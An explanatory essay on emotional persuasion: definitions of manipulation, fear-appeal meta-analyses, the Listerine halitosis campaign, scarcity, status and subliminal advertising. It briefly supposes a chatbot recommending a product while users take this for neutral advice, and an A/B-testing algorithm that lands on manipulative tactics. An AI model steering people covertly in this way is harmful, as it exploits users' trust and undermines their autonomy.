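# How advertising, recommendation and AI steer people's preferences through fear and desire

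## What it means to manipulate a preference

Advertisers, social media platforms and AI chatbots all influence what people buy, watch and believe. Much of that influence works through emotion. A message raises a fear (of illness, of being left out) or a desire (for status, for comfort) and then offers a way to relieve or satisfy it. Critics of advertising have objected to this since at least the 1950s, and its defenders have replied that adverts mostly inform people or have little influence. Software that adjusts its messages to each person has revived the argument.

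The popular version of the claim describes a deliberate scheme. Michael Moore (2001) interviewed the musician Marilyn Manson for *Bowling for Columbine*, his 2002 documentary about the Columbine High School shooting. Manson described television news that shows floods, AIDS and murder, then cuts to commercials for a car and a toothpaste. In a fan-kept transcript, he calls this "a campaign of fear and consumption" and summarizes it as "keep everyone afraid, and they'll consume." He had made nearly the same point four months earlier to Anita Sarko (2001), in *Marilyn Manson by Anita Sarko*.

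Manson's remark combines two mechanisms. One is spillover, where frightening news makes viewers readier to buy things that have nothing to do with the news. The other is fear created by the advert itself, as in Manson's example of being told to buy toothpaste or nobody will talk to you because of your bad breath. Each needs its own evidence. The word "campaign" also implies intent, which sales figures can't confirm. Researchers can test whether fear makes people buy, how much more they buy than they would have anyway, and whether they notice. The same questions apply to desire, which Manson leaves out.

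### Choice, belief and preference

Suppose Ana usually buys a $3 tube of toothpaste, but one day buys a $7 tube that promises fresh breath. Her choice is the tube she bought. Her beliefs are what she thinks is true of the two tubes, such as that the $7 one works better. Her preference is the tube she would rank higher after thinking it over.

Ana's choice, beliefs and preferences can each change without the others. If the shop hides the $3 tube on the bottom shelf, only her choice changes. If she reads that the $7 tube works better, her belief changes and her choice follows, but she may still want decent breath at a fair price, as she always has. Her preference has changed only if she now cares about fresh breath more than she did, and would still care on reflection.

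Most experiments measure choices because they are easy to count, so the results are weaker evidence about preferences than the headlines tend to suggest. To find out whether Ana's preference changed, a researcher would have to ask her again later, when the advert was gone and she had the facts.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

In its broad sense, "persuasion" means any attempt to change a belief, preference or action through communication, whether or not the reasons given are good. In *Online Manipulation*, the philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) use the word only in a narrower sense, for giving people reasons or open incentives that they can weigh for themselves. The broad sense suits experiments better, because a count of changed minds does not show whether the reasons were good.

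The seller of the $7 tube has several ways to get it into Ana's basket:

- He can reason with her, by showing her a trial of the ingredient, or openly offer her a discount. She can take it or leave it.
- He can coerce her, which means leaving her no acceptable alternative. A shopkeeper could hardly do this with toothpaste, but an employer who sacked staff for using a rival brand would manage it.
- He can deceive her, by printing on the box that dentists tested the product when none did. Deception works by planting a false belief.
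- He can nudge her, by putting the tube at eye level. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term for a change in how a choice is laid out that shifts behaviour predictably, forbids nothing and leaves prices roughly alone.
- He can manipulate her. When Ana speaks, he takes half a step back and glances away, and a minute later he mentions the fresh-breath tube. He has told no lie and removed no option. She reasons her way to the $7 tube from a worry that he gave her.

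Susser and colleagues point out that coercion and rational persuasion both leave a person's ability to decide intact. Someone with a gun to their head knows exactly why they are handing over the money, but Ana, after the half-step back, could not fully explain why she bought the tube.

Playing on fear is a standard example of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging and gaslighting. The tenth is to focus someone's attention on something they fear about an option, and then heighten the fear.

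### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser and colleagues argue that being hidden is what makes an influence manipulative. They compare two cases. In the first, you love martinis but ought not to drink, and your friends parade martinis in front of you until you give in. You made a poor decision, but it was your own, because you knew what they were doing and could weigh it against everything else you knew. In the second, other friends want to keep you sober, so they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You stay sober, which is the better decision, but they have manipulated you, because their plan shaped your thinking without your knowledge.

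Most people would call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, even though both are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues, who hold that manipulation must be hidden, accept that such open pressure doesn't count. They argue that if you know someone is working on your guilt, either you can't resist and have been coerced, or you can resist but don't, and have acted for a bad reason.

Sunstein asks what exactly must be out in the open for an influence not to count as hidden. A government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs, for example, does not explain the psychology of disgust to smokers. Susser and colleagues answer that a rough understanding is enough, and smokers can see that a health agency wants to scare them off cigarettes. The influence would count as hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings in order to drive people from smoking to drink. On this account,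 an open appeal to fear is not manipulation.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden. He grants that hiddenness clearly separates manipulation from coercion, but he thinks overt guilt trips are plain counterexamples. On his account, a manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the target any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Klenk first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he changed the term to "indifference" because readers kept picturing lazy manipulators, when many of them plan with great care.

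Noggle looks at the target's state of mind instead. In a 1996 paper he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard to meet (an emotion should fit the situation, for example) and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short of it. In his 2025 version, the "Mistake Account", manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, as when a parent worn down by nagging buys a child a phone. Noggle concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that grouping pressure with trickery in this way may not convince everyone.

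On all three accounts, the shopkeeper's half-step back counts as manipulation, at least if nothing is wrong with Ana's breath. The accounts differ on a poster by the till that shows strangers recoiling from a woman as she speaks. For Susser and colleagues, the poster does not manipulate Ana, because she knows what posters are for. For Klenk, it does if the advertiser chose the picture only because it sells. For Noggle, it depends on whether the poster leaves her more worried than her breath warrants.

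If manipulation is hidden by definition, experiments can't test whether people notice it. It seems better to define manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, and to measure separately whether people notice it. Noggle's entry describes a problem with this definition. Read literally, "bypassing reason" excludes guilt trips and peer pressure, because their targets do think about what to do, but a looser reading includes dressing well for a job interview. Noggle's test of proportion helps with fear in particular, where the question is whether the worry is bigger than the risk, though it leaves plenty of borderline cases. Lawmakers need to know what to prohibit, so they have written narrower definitions.

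Theorists also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, and software makes the question pressing. Susser and colleagues hold that a manipulator must intend the influence to be hidden. Noggle describes an algorithm that tests many versions of a page and keeps whichever sells most. It could settle on a tactic that anyone would call manipulative if a human seller used it, although nobody chose it. One response is that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. Klenk's account needs less adjustment, because the algorithm selects only for sales, regardless of whether the customer has a reason to buy.

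### Harm in the outcome and harm in the process

Ana may have wasted $4 on the $7 tube, which is a harm in the outcome that can be measured in money. But if the tube suits her better than the old one, she has lost nothing, and many people would still say the shopkeeper wronged her by how he sold it to her. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) acknowledge the economic harm but regard the damage to autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own decisions, as the deeper harm.

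Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when it leaves people worse off. Noggle's entry describes a woman who has resolved to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away does her good, but another way of helping her would still have been better. The view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy also has critics. Sarah Buss has argued that manipulation does not take the choice away from its target, and that much of it, in courtship for instance, is benign or even valuable.

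The distinction between harming people and wronging them limits what an experiment can establish. A trial may show that a message moved 10 people in 100 to the more expensive product. Whether that left them worse off depends on the product, and whether it wronged them depends on how the message moved them, which has no agreed unit of measurement.

### Wants that advertisers create

The argument about advertising in the 1950s was more about preferences than single choices. In *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), the journalist Vance Packard accused advertisers of using psychoanalytic research to exploit people's "hidden weaknesses and frailties". He objected to the industry's methods, which he said bypassed people's judgement.

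A year later, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a more ambitious argument in *The Affluent Society*. Economists usually justify more production by pointing to the wants it satisfies. Galbraith observed that in a rich country, producers also create many of those wants, through advertising and through the example of what the neighbours own. He called this the dependence effect. If wants depend on production, then satisfying them cannot show that the production was worth having. He compared the consumer to a man assailed by demons that make him crave sometimes silk shirts and sometimes orange squash. Getting rid of the demons would help such a man as much as getting the goods.

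Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that a want can matter even though other people helped to form it. He argued that nearly all wants beyond food, shelter and sex come from other people. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but that does not make novels unimportant. Hayek added that a producer competes with other producers and is only one influence among many, so it cannot determine what people want.

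Hayek seems to be right that a want is not discredited just because it came from outside, since almost all wants do. But his reply does not show that every way of producing a want is acceptable, so it does not answer Packard's complaint about method. A better question about an advertised want is whether the person would keep it after seeing how it came about.

The rest of the disagreement is about how powerful advertising is, which neither man measured. Michael Phillips, who reviewed a large body of evidence in 1997, concluded that some advertising manipulates people but that the critics vastly overestimate its power.

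### Three ways of not noticing

People who say that adverts work "without our noticing" can mean any of three things.

Ana might miss the stimulus itself. This is the idea behind subliminal advertising, where a message appears too briefly for anyone to see it.

She might see it but not recognize it as persuasion. For example, an actress she admires brushes her teeth in a film, and the tube faces the camera because the manufacturer paid for that. Or a chatbot recommends the $7 tube, and she takes this for neutral advice.

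Or Ana might see the poster, know that it is an advert, and wrongly believe that it had no effect on her. This is the hardest of the three cases for her to detect, because she cannot observe what she would have bought without the poster. A researcher can only estimate the effect for a group, by comparing people who saw the poster with similar people who did not.

People can be unaware of an influence, its purpose or its effect, and each kind of unawareness calls for a different question: "what did you see?", "what was it for?" or "did it change what you bought?" A reported detection rate, the share of people who say that someone was steering them, means little unless one knows which question the researchers asked. Susser and colleagues worry mainly about the first two kinds of hidden influence. They think a rough understanding of an influence is enough, and someone who recognises an advert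 but underestimates its effect has that understanding.

### Reading the numbers

Studies of persuasion report results in several units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 100 shoppers to a plain shelf and 100 to the same shelf with the frightening poster. At the plain shelf 20 people buy the $7 tube, and at the shelf with the poster 30 do. The researcher also asks everyone to rate from 0 to 10 how much they want the tube. The average rating is 5.0 at the plain shelf and 5.6 at the shelf with the poster. The standard deviation of individual ratings, the usual measure of how far they spread around their average, is 2.

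| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 30% − 20% | 10 points |
| Odds ratio | (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) | 1.71 |
| Effect size (d) | (5.6 − 5.0) ÷ 2 | 0.3 |

The percentage-point figure is the easiest to use. For every 100 shoppers who passed the poster, about 10 more bought the tube. A newspaper might correctly report the same result as a 50% increase, since 10 is half of 20.

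Odds are the number of buyers divided by the number of non-buyers. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.71 means that the odds of buying were 71% higher with the poster, which is not the same as shoppers being 71% more likely to buy. The ratio also doesn't show how many shoppers would have bought anyway. If only 1 shopper in 1,000 bought the tube without the poster, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that to about 1.7 in 1,000, a gain of 0.07 percentage points. The same odds ratio can therefore mean a much larger gain in a laboratory study, where many people buy, than in a field study of adverts that hardly anyone acts on.

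Effect size is used for scores rather than yes-or-no outcomes. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.3, the two groups' scores overlap heavily. If one shopper is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the poster will want the tube more about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the poster did nothing.

All of these figures are estimates, and chance alone can produce a difference between the groups. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 10-point difference runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the poster may have had no effect. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 6 to 14 points.

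## Laboratory experiments on fear and desire

In a typical laboratory experiment on fear, psychologists randomly assign people to see a frightening message, a milder one, or none. They then ask the participants what they think and intend to do, and occasionally check what they did. Because only chance decided who saw which message, a difference too large to be luck must come from the message. But people in a laboratory pay attention to a message they might skip at home, and they can state an intention without having to act on it.

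### How a fear appeal works

Trying to change people's behaviour by frightening them can fail. In one of the earliest experiments, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach (1953) gave American high-school students one of three talks on dental hygiene. The most frightening talk dwelt on diseased gums and warned of far worse. A week later, the share of students whose habits had improved exceeded the share whose habits had got worse by 36 percentage points after the mildest talk, but by only 8 points after the most frightening one. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described three reactions to frightening topics: people stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or avoid the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the danger. They called the third reaction defensive avoidance.

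Later theories tried to predict when fear leads to action and when it leads to avoidance. The best known is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It describes two judgements, made in order:

1. The reader judges the threat. How bad would it be (severity), and could it happen to me (susceptibility)? If the threat seems trivial or remote, she loses interest and the message does nothing.
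2. If the threat seems both serious and personal, she becomes afraid and judges the remedy. Does it work (response efficacy), and can I carry it out (self-efficacy)?

If she answers yes to both questions about the remedy, she acts to remove the danger, which Witte calls danger control. If she answers no to either, she is still afraid, so she tries to reduce the fear instead. This is fear control, which includes defensive avoidance. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of a driver who sees a frightening film about texting while driving. If he thinks he can stop, he does. Otherwise he persuades himself that he can text safely while driving and keeps doing it.

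An experiment on smokers by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella (2009) fits the model more closely than most experiments do. Among 277 people whose messages offered little reassurance about quitting, a stronger threat had no effect on the intention to quit (d = −0.01). Among 278 whose messages offered a lot of reassurance, a stronger threat had a large effect (d = 0.81).

### A seller who supplies the threat and the remedy

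Lambert Pharmacal had sold Listerine since the 1880s, mostly as an antiseptic for surgeons and dentists. In the 1920s the company began to advertise it as a mouthwash for "halitosis", a medical word for bad breath that few customers knew. One famous advert from the middle of the decade tells the story of Edna, who is charming, approaching thirty and "often a bridesmaid but never a bride". The copy goes through each of Witte's judgements, nearly seventy years before she described them:

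- **Severity.** Edna may never marry, which the advert treats as a tragedy.
- **Susceptibility.** You rarely know when you have halitosis, and even your closest friends won't tell you.
- **Response efficacy.** Halitosis usually yields to regular use of Listerine, which surgeons have relied on for years.
- **Self-efficacy.** All you have to do is gargle. The advert barely needs to mention this.

The claim about susceptibility is the cleverest part of the advert. A reader would normally be reassured that her friends have never complained about her breath, but the advert presents their silence as a sign that it is bad. She can't easily rule this out, so the advert can worry even people whose breath is fine. It therefore plausibly counts as manipulation under Noggle's test of proportion.

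The historian Roland Marchand reports that the company's earnings rose from about $100,000 a year at the start of the 1920s to more than $4 million in 1927. We can't tell how much of this rise was due to the Edna advert, because the company was also spending heavily on advertising in a growing economy, and no comparison group saw cheerful adverts instead.

### The average effect of a fear appeal

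The largest attempt to measure what fear adds is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 127 papers covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every experiment compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one or with no message. For each sample, the researchers averaged all the measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score.

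The average effect was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), about the same as the imaginary poster's effect on how much shoppers wanted the $7 toothpaste.

Some kinds of appeal did better than others:

| Feature of the appeal | Average effect (d) with it | Average effect (d) without it |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the remedy works or that the audience can carry it out | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Recommends a one-time action, not a repeated one | 0.43 | 0.21 |
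| Stresses both severity and personal risk (compared with neither) | 0.39 | 0.12 |

Appeals also worked slightly better in samples with more women, with the effect increasing by about 0.03 for each extra 10 percentage points of women. These are mostly comparisons between different experiments, so other differences between the experiments might explain them. Vaccination, for example, differs from dieting in many ways besides being a one-time action.

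In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of appeal that reliably backfired, but individual experiments varied widely. In one from 1966, 52 smokers moved sharply away from the recommended action (d = −1.57).

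Only 71 of the samples measured how afraid people felt. In those, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation (d = 1.00) but moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30, so it seems much easier to scare people than to change what they think or do. About four in five samples were measured on the day of the message, so most of the evidence is short-term. The minority that researchers followed for more than two weeks showed effects at least as large on average, which is some evidence that the influence lasts beyond the first day.

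### Whether the threat or the remedy does the work

Health organisations disagree about whether to use fear. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours it, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers it ineffective. Among researchers, the main sceptics are the Dutch psychologists Gerjo Kok, Robert Ruiter and their colleagues. They argue that people change their behaviour when they learn how to cope with a danger and, above all, come to believe that they can. In their view, making the danger more vivid adds little and drives people who lack that confidence into denial.

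Supporters and sceptics of fear appeals agree that the effect of fear on behaviour depends on efficacy. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) found the most behaviour change when strong fear came with strong efficacy messages, and the most defensiveness when it came with weak ones. The sceptics Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) used stricter criteria in *Threatening communication*, including only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour. In those experiments, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect size of about 0.31.

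In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters, Kessels and colleagues (2018) went further and concluded that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals. In *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, White and Albarracín (2018) replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Albarracín also co-wrote the 2015 meta-analysis and a later one that directly examined efficacy.

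The later analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), covered only intentions and behaviour, in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. It separated the claim that the remedy works from the claim that people can carry it out (self-efficacy), which earlier reviews had often combined. Saying that the remedy works roughly doubled the effect of a fear appeal, from 0.18 to 0.35. Telling people that they could carry it out made no measurable difference (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without). These results fit poorly with Kok and Ruiter's view that self-efficacy is the more important of the two, and with Witte's model, which requires both.

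However, only one of the 84 papers that Bigsby and Albarracín used had varied self-efficacy on its own, so their data can hardly show whether it matters. A smaller analysis in the same paper gives the sceptics some support. It covered 19 comparisons in which everyone received a frightening message but only some received good news about the remedy. The good news had an effect of 0.79, far larger than the usual effect of fear itself. That figure probably overstates the benefit of good news, because some of the comparison messages told people that the remedy was useless or difficult, which few real campaigns would do.

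Much of the disagreement seems to come from confusing what a message says with what its audience believes. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work even without an efficacy statement, though less well. But an appeal that doesn't mention the remedy may still reach people who already trust the remedy. Ana, for example, already knows that she can brush her teeth, whether or not a poster says so. Kok and Ruiter are probably right about a heavy smoker who has failed to quit five times, and Tannenbaum and colleagues are probably right about most of the students in their samples.

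The sceptics have a stronger case about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in uptake between people shown a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal and people shown one without.

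In an experiment with about 370 people, *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* found that intentions to take precautions were almost the same after a more threatening article as after a milder one (averages of 57.99 and 58.12). But the more threatening article raised the sense of threat by only a third of a point, about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the experiment was a weak test of whether fear changes intentions.

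### From health advice to purchases

Almost none of this research is about shopping. Of the 245 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could classify, 202 concerned health, and the rest covered topics such as driving and the environment. Health topics made up 80% of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis. The average effect was about the same for health (0.28) as for other topics (0.31), which suggests that the mechanism is not specific to health. But the messages on other topics were also mostly good advice rather than attempts to sell something.

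A few experiments come closer to a sales pitch. Michael LaTour and colleagues (1996) showed women either a milder or a more frightening video advertising a stun gun. The 2015 meta-analysis lists their result as an effect of 0.29 on attitudes and intentions among 305 women, the same as the overall average. In *When information security depends on font size*, an experiment with nearly 1,500 people, a prominent and threatening security warning produced more fear and a stronger intention to take precautions than a faint and mild one, though the differences were small and the researchers were not selling anything.

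Fear may work better for a seller than for a health agency. The agency often asks people to go years without something they enjoy, while the seller asks for one easy action and always says that the product works. In the meta-analysis, both features of the seller's message were associated with larger effects. Listerine's advertising had nearly all the features associated with larger effects.

However, people have good reason to distrust someone who profits from their fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues suspect that the same warning would persuade less if it came from a company than from a respected public body, but too few experiments described the source for them to check. A meta-analysis of emotional advertising, cited in the vaccination review, found that such advertising changes what people think of a brand more than what they intend to buy. A reasonable guess is that a frightening advert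 for a product has an effect of around 0.3 on attitudes and less on purchases, but testing this would take more experiments like the one with the stun gun.

### Whether general anxiety makes people spend

The evidence so far concerns threats presented with a remedy. Manson makes a larger claim, that fear also affects unrelated purchases. The closest laboratory evidence for this comes from research on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with knowing they will die by clinging to whatever makes them feel valuable. In a consumer society, that might include money and possessions.

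Tim Kasser and Kennon Sheldon (2000) asked students to write about either their own death or listening to music, and then to predict their finances fifteen years ahead. Those who wrote about death expected to be richer and to spend more on pleasures. In a second experiment, students ran imaginary timber companies that shared a forest, and those who had thought about death planned to cut down more of it. Naomi Mandel and Steven Heine (1999) reported that reminders of death raised interest in a Lexus and a Rolex, but not in a cheap car or a tin of Pringles. Jamie Arndt, Sheldon Solomon, Kasser and Sheldon (2004) reviewed such findings in *The Urge to Splurge*.

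These experiments were small and mostly measured forecasts and stated interest, without requiring participants to spend money. They rested on a larger body of work that looked very solid at the time. A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Burke and colleagues covered 277 experiments on reminders of death and found an average correlation of 0.35, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.75. In psychology, effects that large are often a sign that failed experiments went unpublished.

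*Many Labs 4* (2022), led by Richard Klein, retested a classic finding. In the original 1994 experiment, Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred the author of an essay praising the United States to the author of one criticizing it. Seventeen laboratories, some advised by the original researchers, repeated the procedure with 1,550 people and found no effect, with or without the advice. Defenders of the theory objected that an early analysis had departed from the project's preregistered plan, and that following the plan gave more favourable results in the advised laboratories. The published version addressed this objection and still found no effect.

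*Many Labs 4* did not test spending, so it does not directly refute Kasser and Sheldon, but it removes much of the reason to trust small experiments that use the same technique. The 2015 meta-analysis of fear appeals offers a separate check, because 89 of its samples used messages that mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues used these samples to test three predictions of terror management theory: that mentioning death would strengthen appeals for things that boost self-esteem, such as dieting; that it would weaken appeals to give up things that boost self-esteem, such as tanning; and that messages mentioning death would work better after a delay. The averages leaned in the predicted directions, but none of the differences was clear enough to count as support, and one group contained only six samples.

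There is decent evidence that a specific fear helps promote a specific remedy, but very little that fear in general makes people shop. A general effect could go either way, since an anxious household might save its money instead.

### Scarcity and urgency

Desire is harder to study as a single thing because sellers arouse it in many ways. One is to suggest that the product is running out. Stephen Worchel, Jerry Lee and Akanbi Adewole (1975) offered students a biscuit from a jar that held either ten or two. Students rated the biscuits from the jar of two as more desirable and worth a higher price, but did not rate them as tasting better. In the terms used for Ana's toothpaste, scarcity changed what the students wanted without changing what they got out of it.

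Christopher Barton, Natalina Zlatevska and Harmen Oppewal (2022) pooled 416 results from 131 studies of scarcity in marketing. On average, claims of scarcity raised people's intention to buy, and the most effective kind of claim depended on the product. "Nearly sold out" suggests that other people want the product, "limited edition" suggests that few people can have it, and "ends tonight" suggests that there is no time to compare alternatives.

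The best figures on how much scarcity and urgency messages raise revenue come from outside the laboratory. Will Browne and Mike Swarbrick Jones (2017), who worked for the marketing-software company Qubit, analysed 6,700 experiments on shopping websites. Messages about low stock raised revenue per visitor by an average of 2.9%, and countdown timers and other urgency cues raised it by 1.5%. Qubit sold tools for adding such messages, so it had no motive to understate the effect. Gains this small are still worthwhile for a shop with millions of visitors, whether the shortage is real or invented.

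### Status

Sellers also offer people a way to rank above others. To measure the value of status, a researcher has to separate it from everything else an expensive product provides. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2018) did this in a field experiment with an Indonesian bank. The bank offered some well-off customers a platinum credit card and others an upgrade with the same benefits but without the platinum name and colour. About 21% accepted the platinum card and 14% the plain upgrade, a difference of 7 percentage points, or an odds ratio of about 1.6.

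The same researchers found signs that the card was worth less to its holders when more people could have one, as one would expect if customers were buying a position relative to others. This recalls Galbraith's dependence effect. The experiment shows that a desire for status exists and that a seller can use a label to exploit it, but not that the bank created the desire.

The closest evidence on whether adverts can make people feel inadequate concerns body image. Shelly Grabe, Monique Ward and Janet Hyde (2008) pooled 77 studies of women and media images of thin models. Exposure was associated with greater body dissatisfaction, with an effect size of 0.28. This is almost identical to the average for fear appeals, which may be a coincidence, though an image that makes a woman feel inadequate works in much the same way as the story of Edna. The meta-analysis combined experiments with surveys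 and measured dissatisfaction rather than purchases.

### Pleasant associations

Many adverts show a product next to a beach, a puppy or an attractive couple without making any argument for it. Psychologists study this as evaluative conditioning, a change in how much people like one thing after seeing it paired with another that they like or dislike. In a typical experiment, people watch a series of pictures in which one unfamiliar brand repeatedly appears beside pleasant images and another beside unpleasant ones, and then rate both brands.

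Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2010) combined 214 such studies and found an average effect of 0.52, with a confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.58. This is a medium effect, nearly twice the average for fear. The two figures are not quite comparable, because most conditioning experiments measure how much people like something they had no opinion about a few minutes earlier, while most fear appeals try to change an established habit.

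Researchers have found it harder to change what people choose than what they like. In a much-cited experiment, Gerald Gorn (1982) showed students a slide of a coloured pen while playing music that they liked or disliked, and then let them take a pen home. Of the students who heard music they liked, 79% took the colour they had seen, compared with 30% of those who heard music they disliked. James Kellaris and Anthony Cox (1989) tried three times to reproduce the effect and failed.

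Attitudes toward familiar brands are even harder to change. Bryan Gibson (2008) paired Coke and Pepsi with pleasant and unpleasant words and images. This changed people's automatic reactions to the brands only if they started with no strong preference between the two. Those people were also more likely to choose the brand paired with pleasant words and images, but only if they were thinking about something else while choosing.

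## Experiments on influence people do not notice

People can fail to notice an advert, see it without realising that it is an advert, or recognise it and wrongly believe that it had no effect on them. Researchers study these three cases with quite different experiments. The most famous claim, that messages too brief to see can influence people, has the weakest evidence.

### Messages too brief to see

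In September 1957 a market researcher called James Vicary told reporters in New York that he could sell snacks with invisible adverts. According to the press release, which Rogers (1992) describes, a projector in an unnamed cinema had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on alternate nights, for 1/3,000 of a second at a time, to a total of 45,699 people. Vicary said that popcorn sales rose by almost 58% and Coca-Cola sales by 18%.

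The claim was discredited over the next five years. According to the trade magazine B&T, the manager of the cinema told *Motion Picture Daily* that the experiment had made no difference. Appel recounts in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* that members of Congress and the US broadcasting regulator attended a demonstration in January 1958 and, as expected, saw nothing.

Vokey's *Subliminal Messages* describes two better tests. An independent research company ran a controlled trial of Vicary's machine and found no increase in sales of either product. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Call Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night programme, and nobody called. About 500 viewers wrote in to guess the message, but none guessed correctly. Almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about Vicary's popcorn claim.

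Vicary never published his study. In 1962 he told an interviewer that his company had done no research beyond what it needed to file a patent, and that its data were "too small to be meaningful". Many later accounts say he confessed to inventing the whole experiment, though in the words they quote he still claimed to have some data. He clearly had nothing like the trial he had announced.

Vicary's flashes were probably too short to affect anyone. Vokey distinguishes two thresholds of awareness. Below the subjective threshold, people say they are only guessing, though their guesses may still be better than chance. Below the lower, objective threshold, their guesses are no better than chance. Vokey finds no good evidence that a message below the objective threshold affects anyone, and he puts Vicary's flashes well below it. A real subliminal effect would have to come from the narrow range between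 the two thresholds, where people take in a little without realising it.

Later experiments used longer flashes. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, gave students a dull task that involved watching strings of letters on a screen. Between the strings, the screen briefly showed either "Lipton Ice" or a jumble of letters. The students then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The brand name made them more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. The first experiment had 61 participants. The second had 105 and used salty food to make some of them thirsty. These are small samples to split by both thirst and message, and the students chose soon after the flashes.

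Other researchers have had mixed results:

- Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, found an effect among thirsty people in two studies, one of them in a simulated shop. In a third study they put 15 minutes between the flashes and the choice, and the effect disappeared.
- Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to*, flashed "Red Bull" or a jumble of its letters to 140 adults online. Those who got the brand name rated their intention to order the drink at 3.41 out of 7, against 2.57 for the rest, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. But participants used their own computers, so nobody could control the length of the flash precisely, and the researchers concede that some people may have been faintly aware of the words.
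- Huestegge, in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*, a conference poster, reports a first experiment with 230 people that gave some hints of an effect. A second experiment tested 146 people under the most favourable condition, strong thirst, and found nothing.

Bustin and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that put the average effect of subliminal persuasion at a correlation of about 0.06, equivalent to a d of about 0.12. This may overstate the effect. As Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) points out, an average of published studies is biased if researchers published only their successes or analysed their data in several ways until they found an effect.

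Related experiments have mostly failed to replicate. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* collected 70 close replications of experiments in which a subtle cue was supposed to change behaviour. Only 12 succeeded, all among the 18 that had one of the original researchers on the team. Many of those cues were visible, so the comparison is loose. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* records a closer case, in which two large preregistered experiments failed to reproduce a subliminal effect on people's judgements.

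There may still be a small, short-lived effect on people who already want a drink. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* (Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues, 2013) found that logos could influence responses more than five seconds later. That is long by the standards of this research, but too short for someone to get from an advert to a shop. A warning may also cancel the effect. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues in which 173 students made a hypothetical choice between 7-Up and Nestea, and telling students about the hidden message beforehand protected them from it.

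### Adverts that pass for articles

It is more practical for advertisers to show people adverts that don't look like adverts. The standard account of how people cope with selling is the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In this model, shoppers draw on what they know about the product, the seller and persuasion itself. Persuasion knowledge covers sellers' tactics, why sellers use them, and how to respond. People build it up from childhood, mostly by being sold to.

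Friestad and Wright's central idea is that recognising a tactic changes its meaning. If a shop assistant tells Ana that a coat suits her, she is pleased. If she then remembers that he works on commission, she sees the compliment as a sales tactic. She might discount it a little, or enjoy it and buy the coat anyway, but she can't make that adjustment until something prompts her to think about his motives.

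Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) used shopping scenarios to test when people become suspicious of a salesperson's flattery. Mentally busy people were less suspicious, unless the motive behind the flattery was obvious. So someone can know how selling works and still fail to apply that knowledge while thinking about something else.

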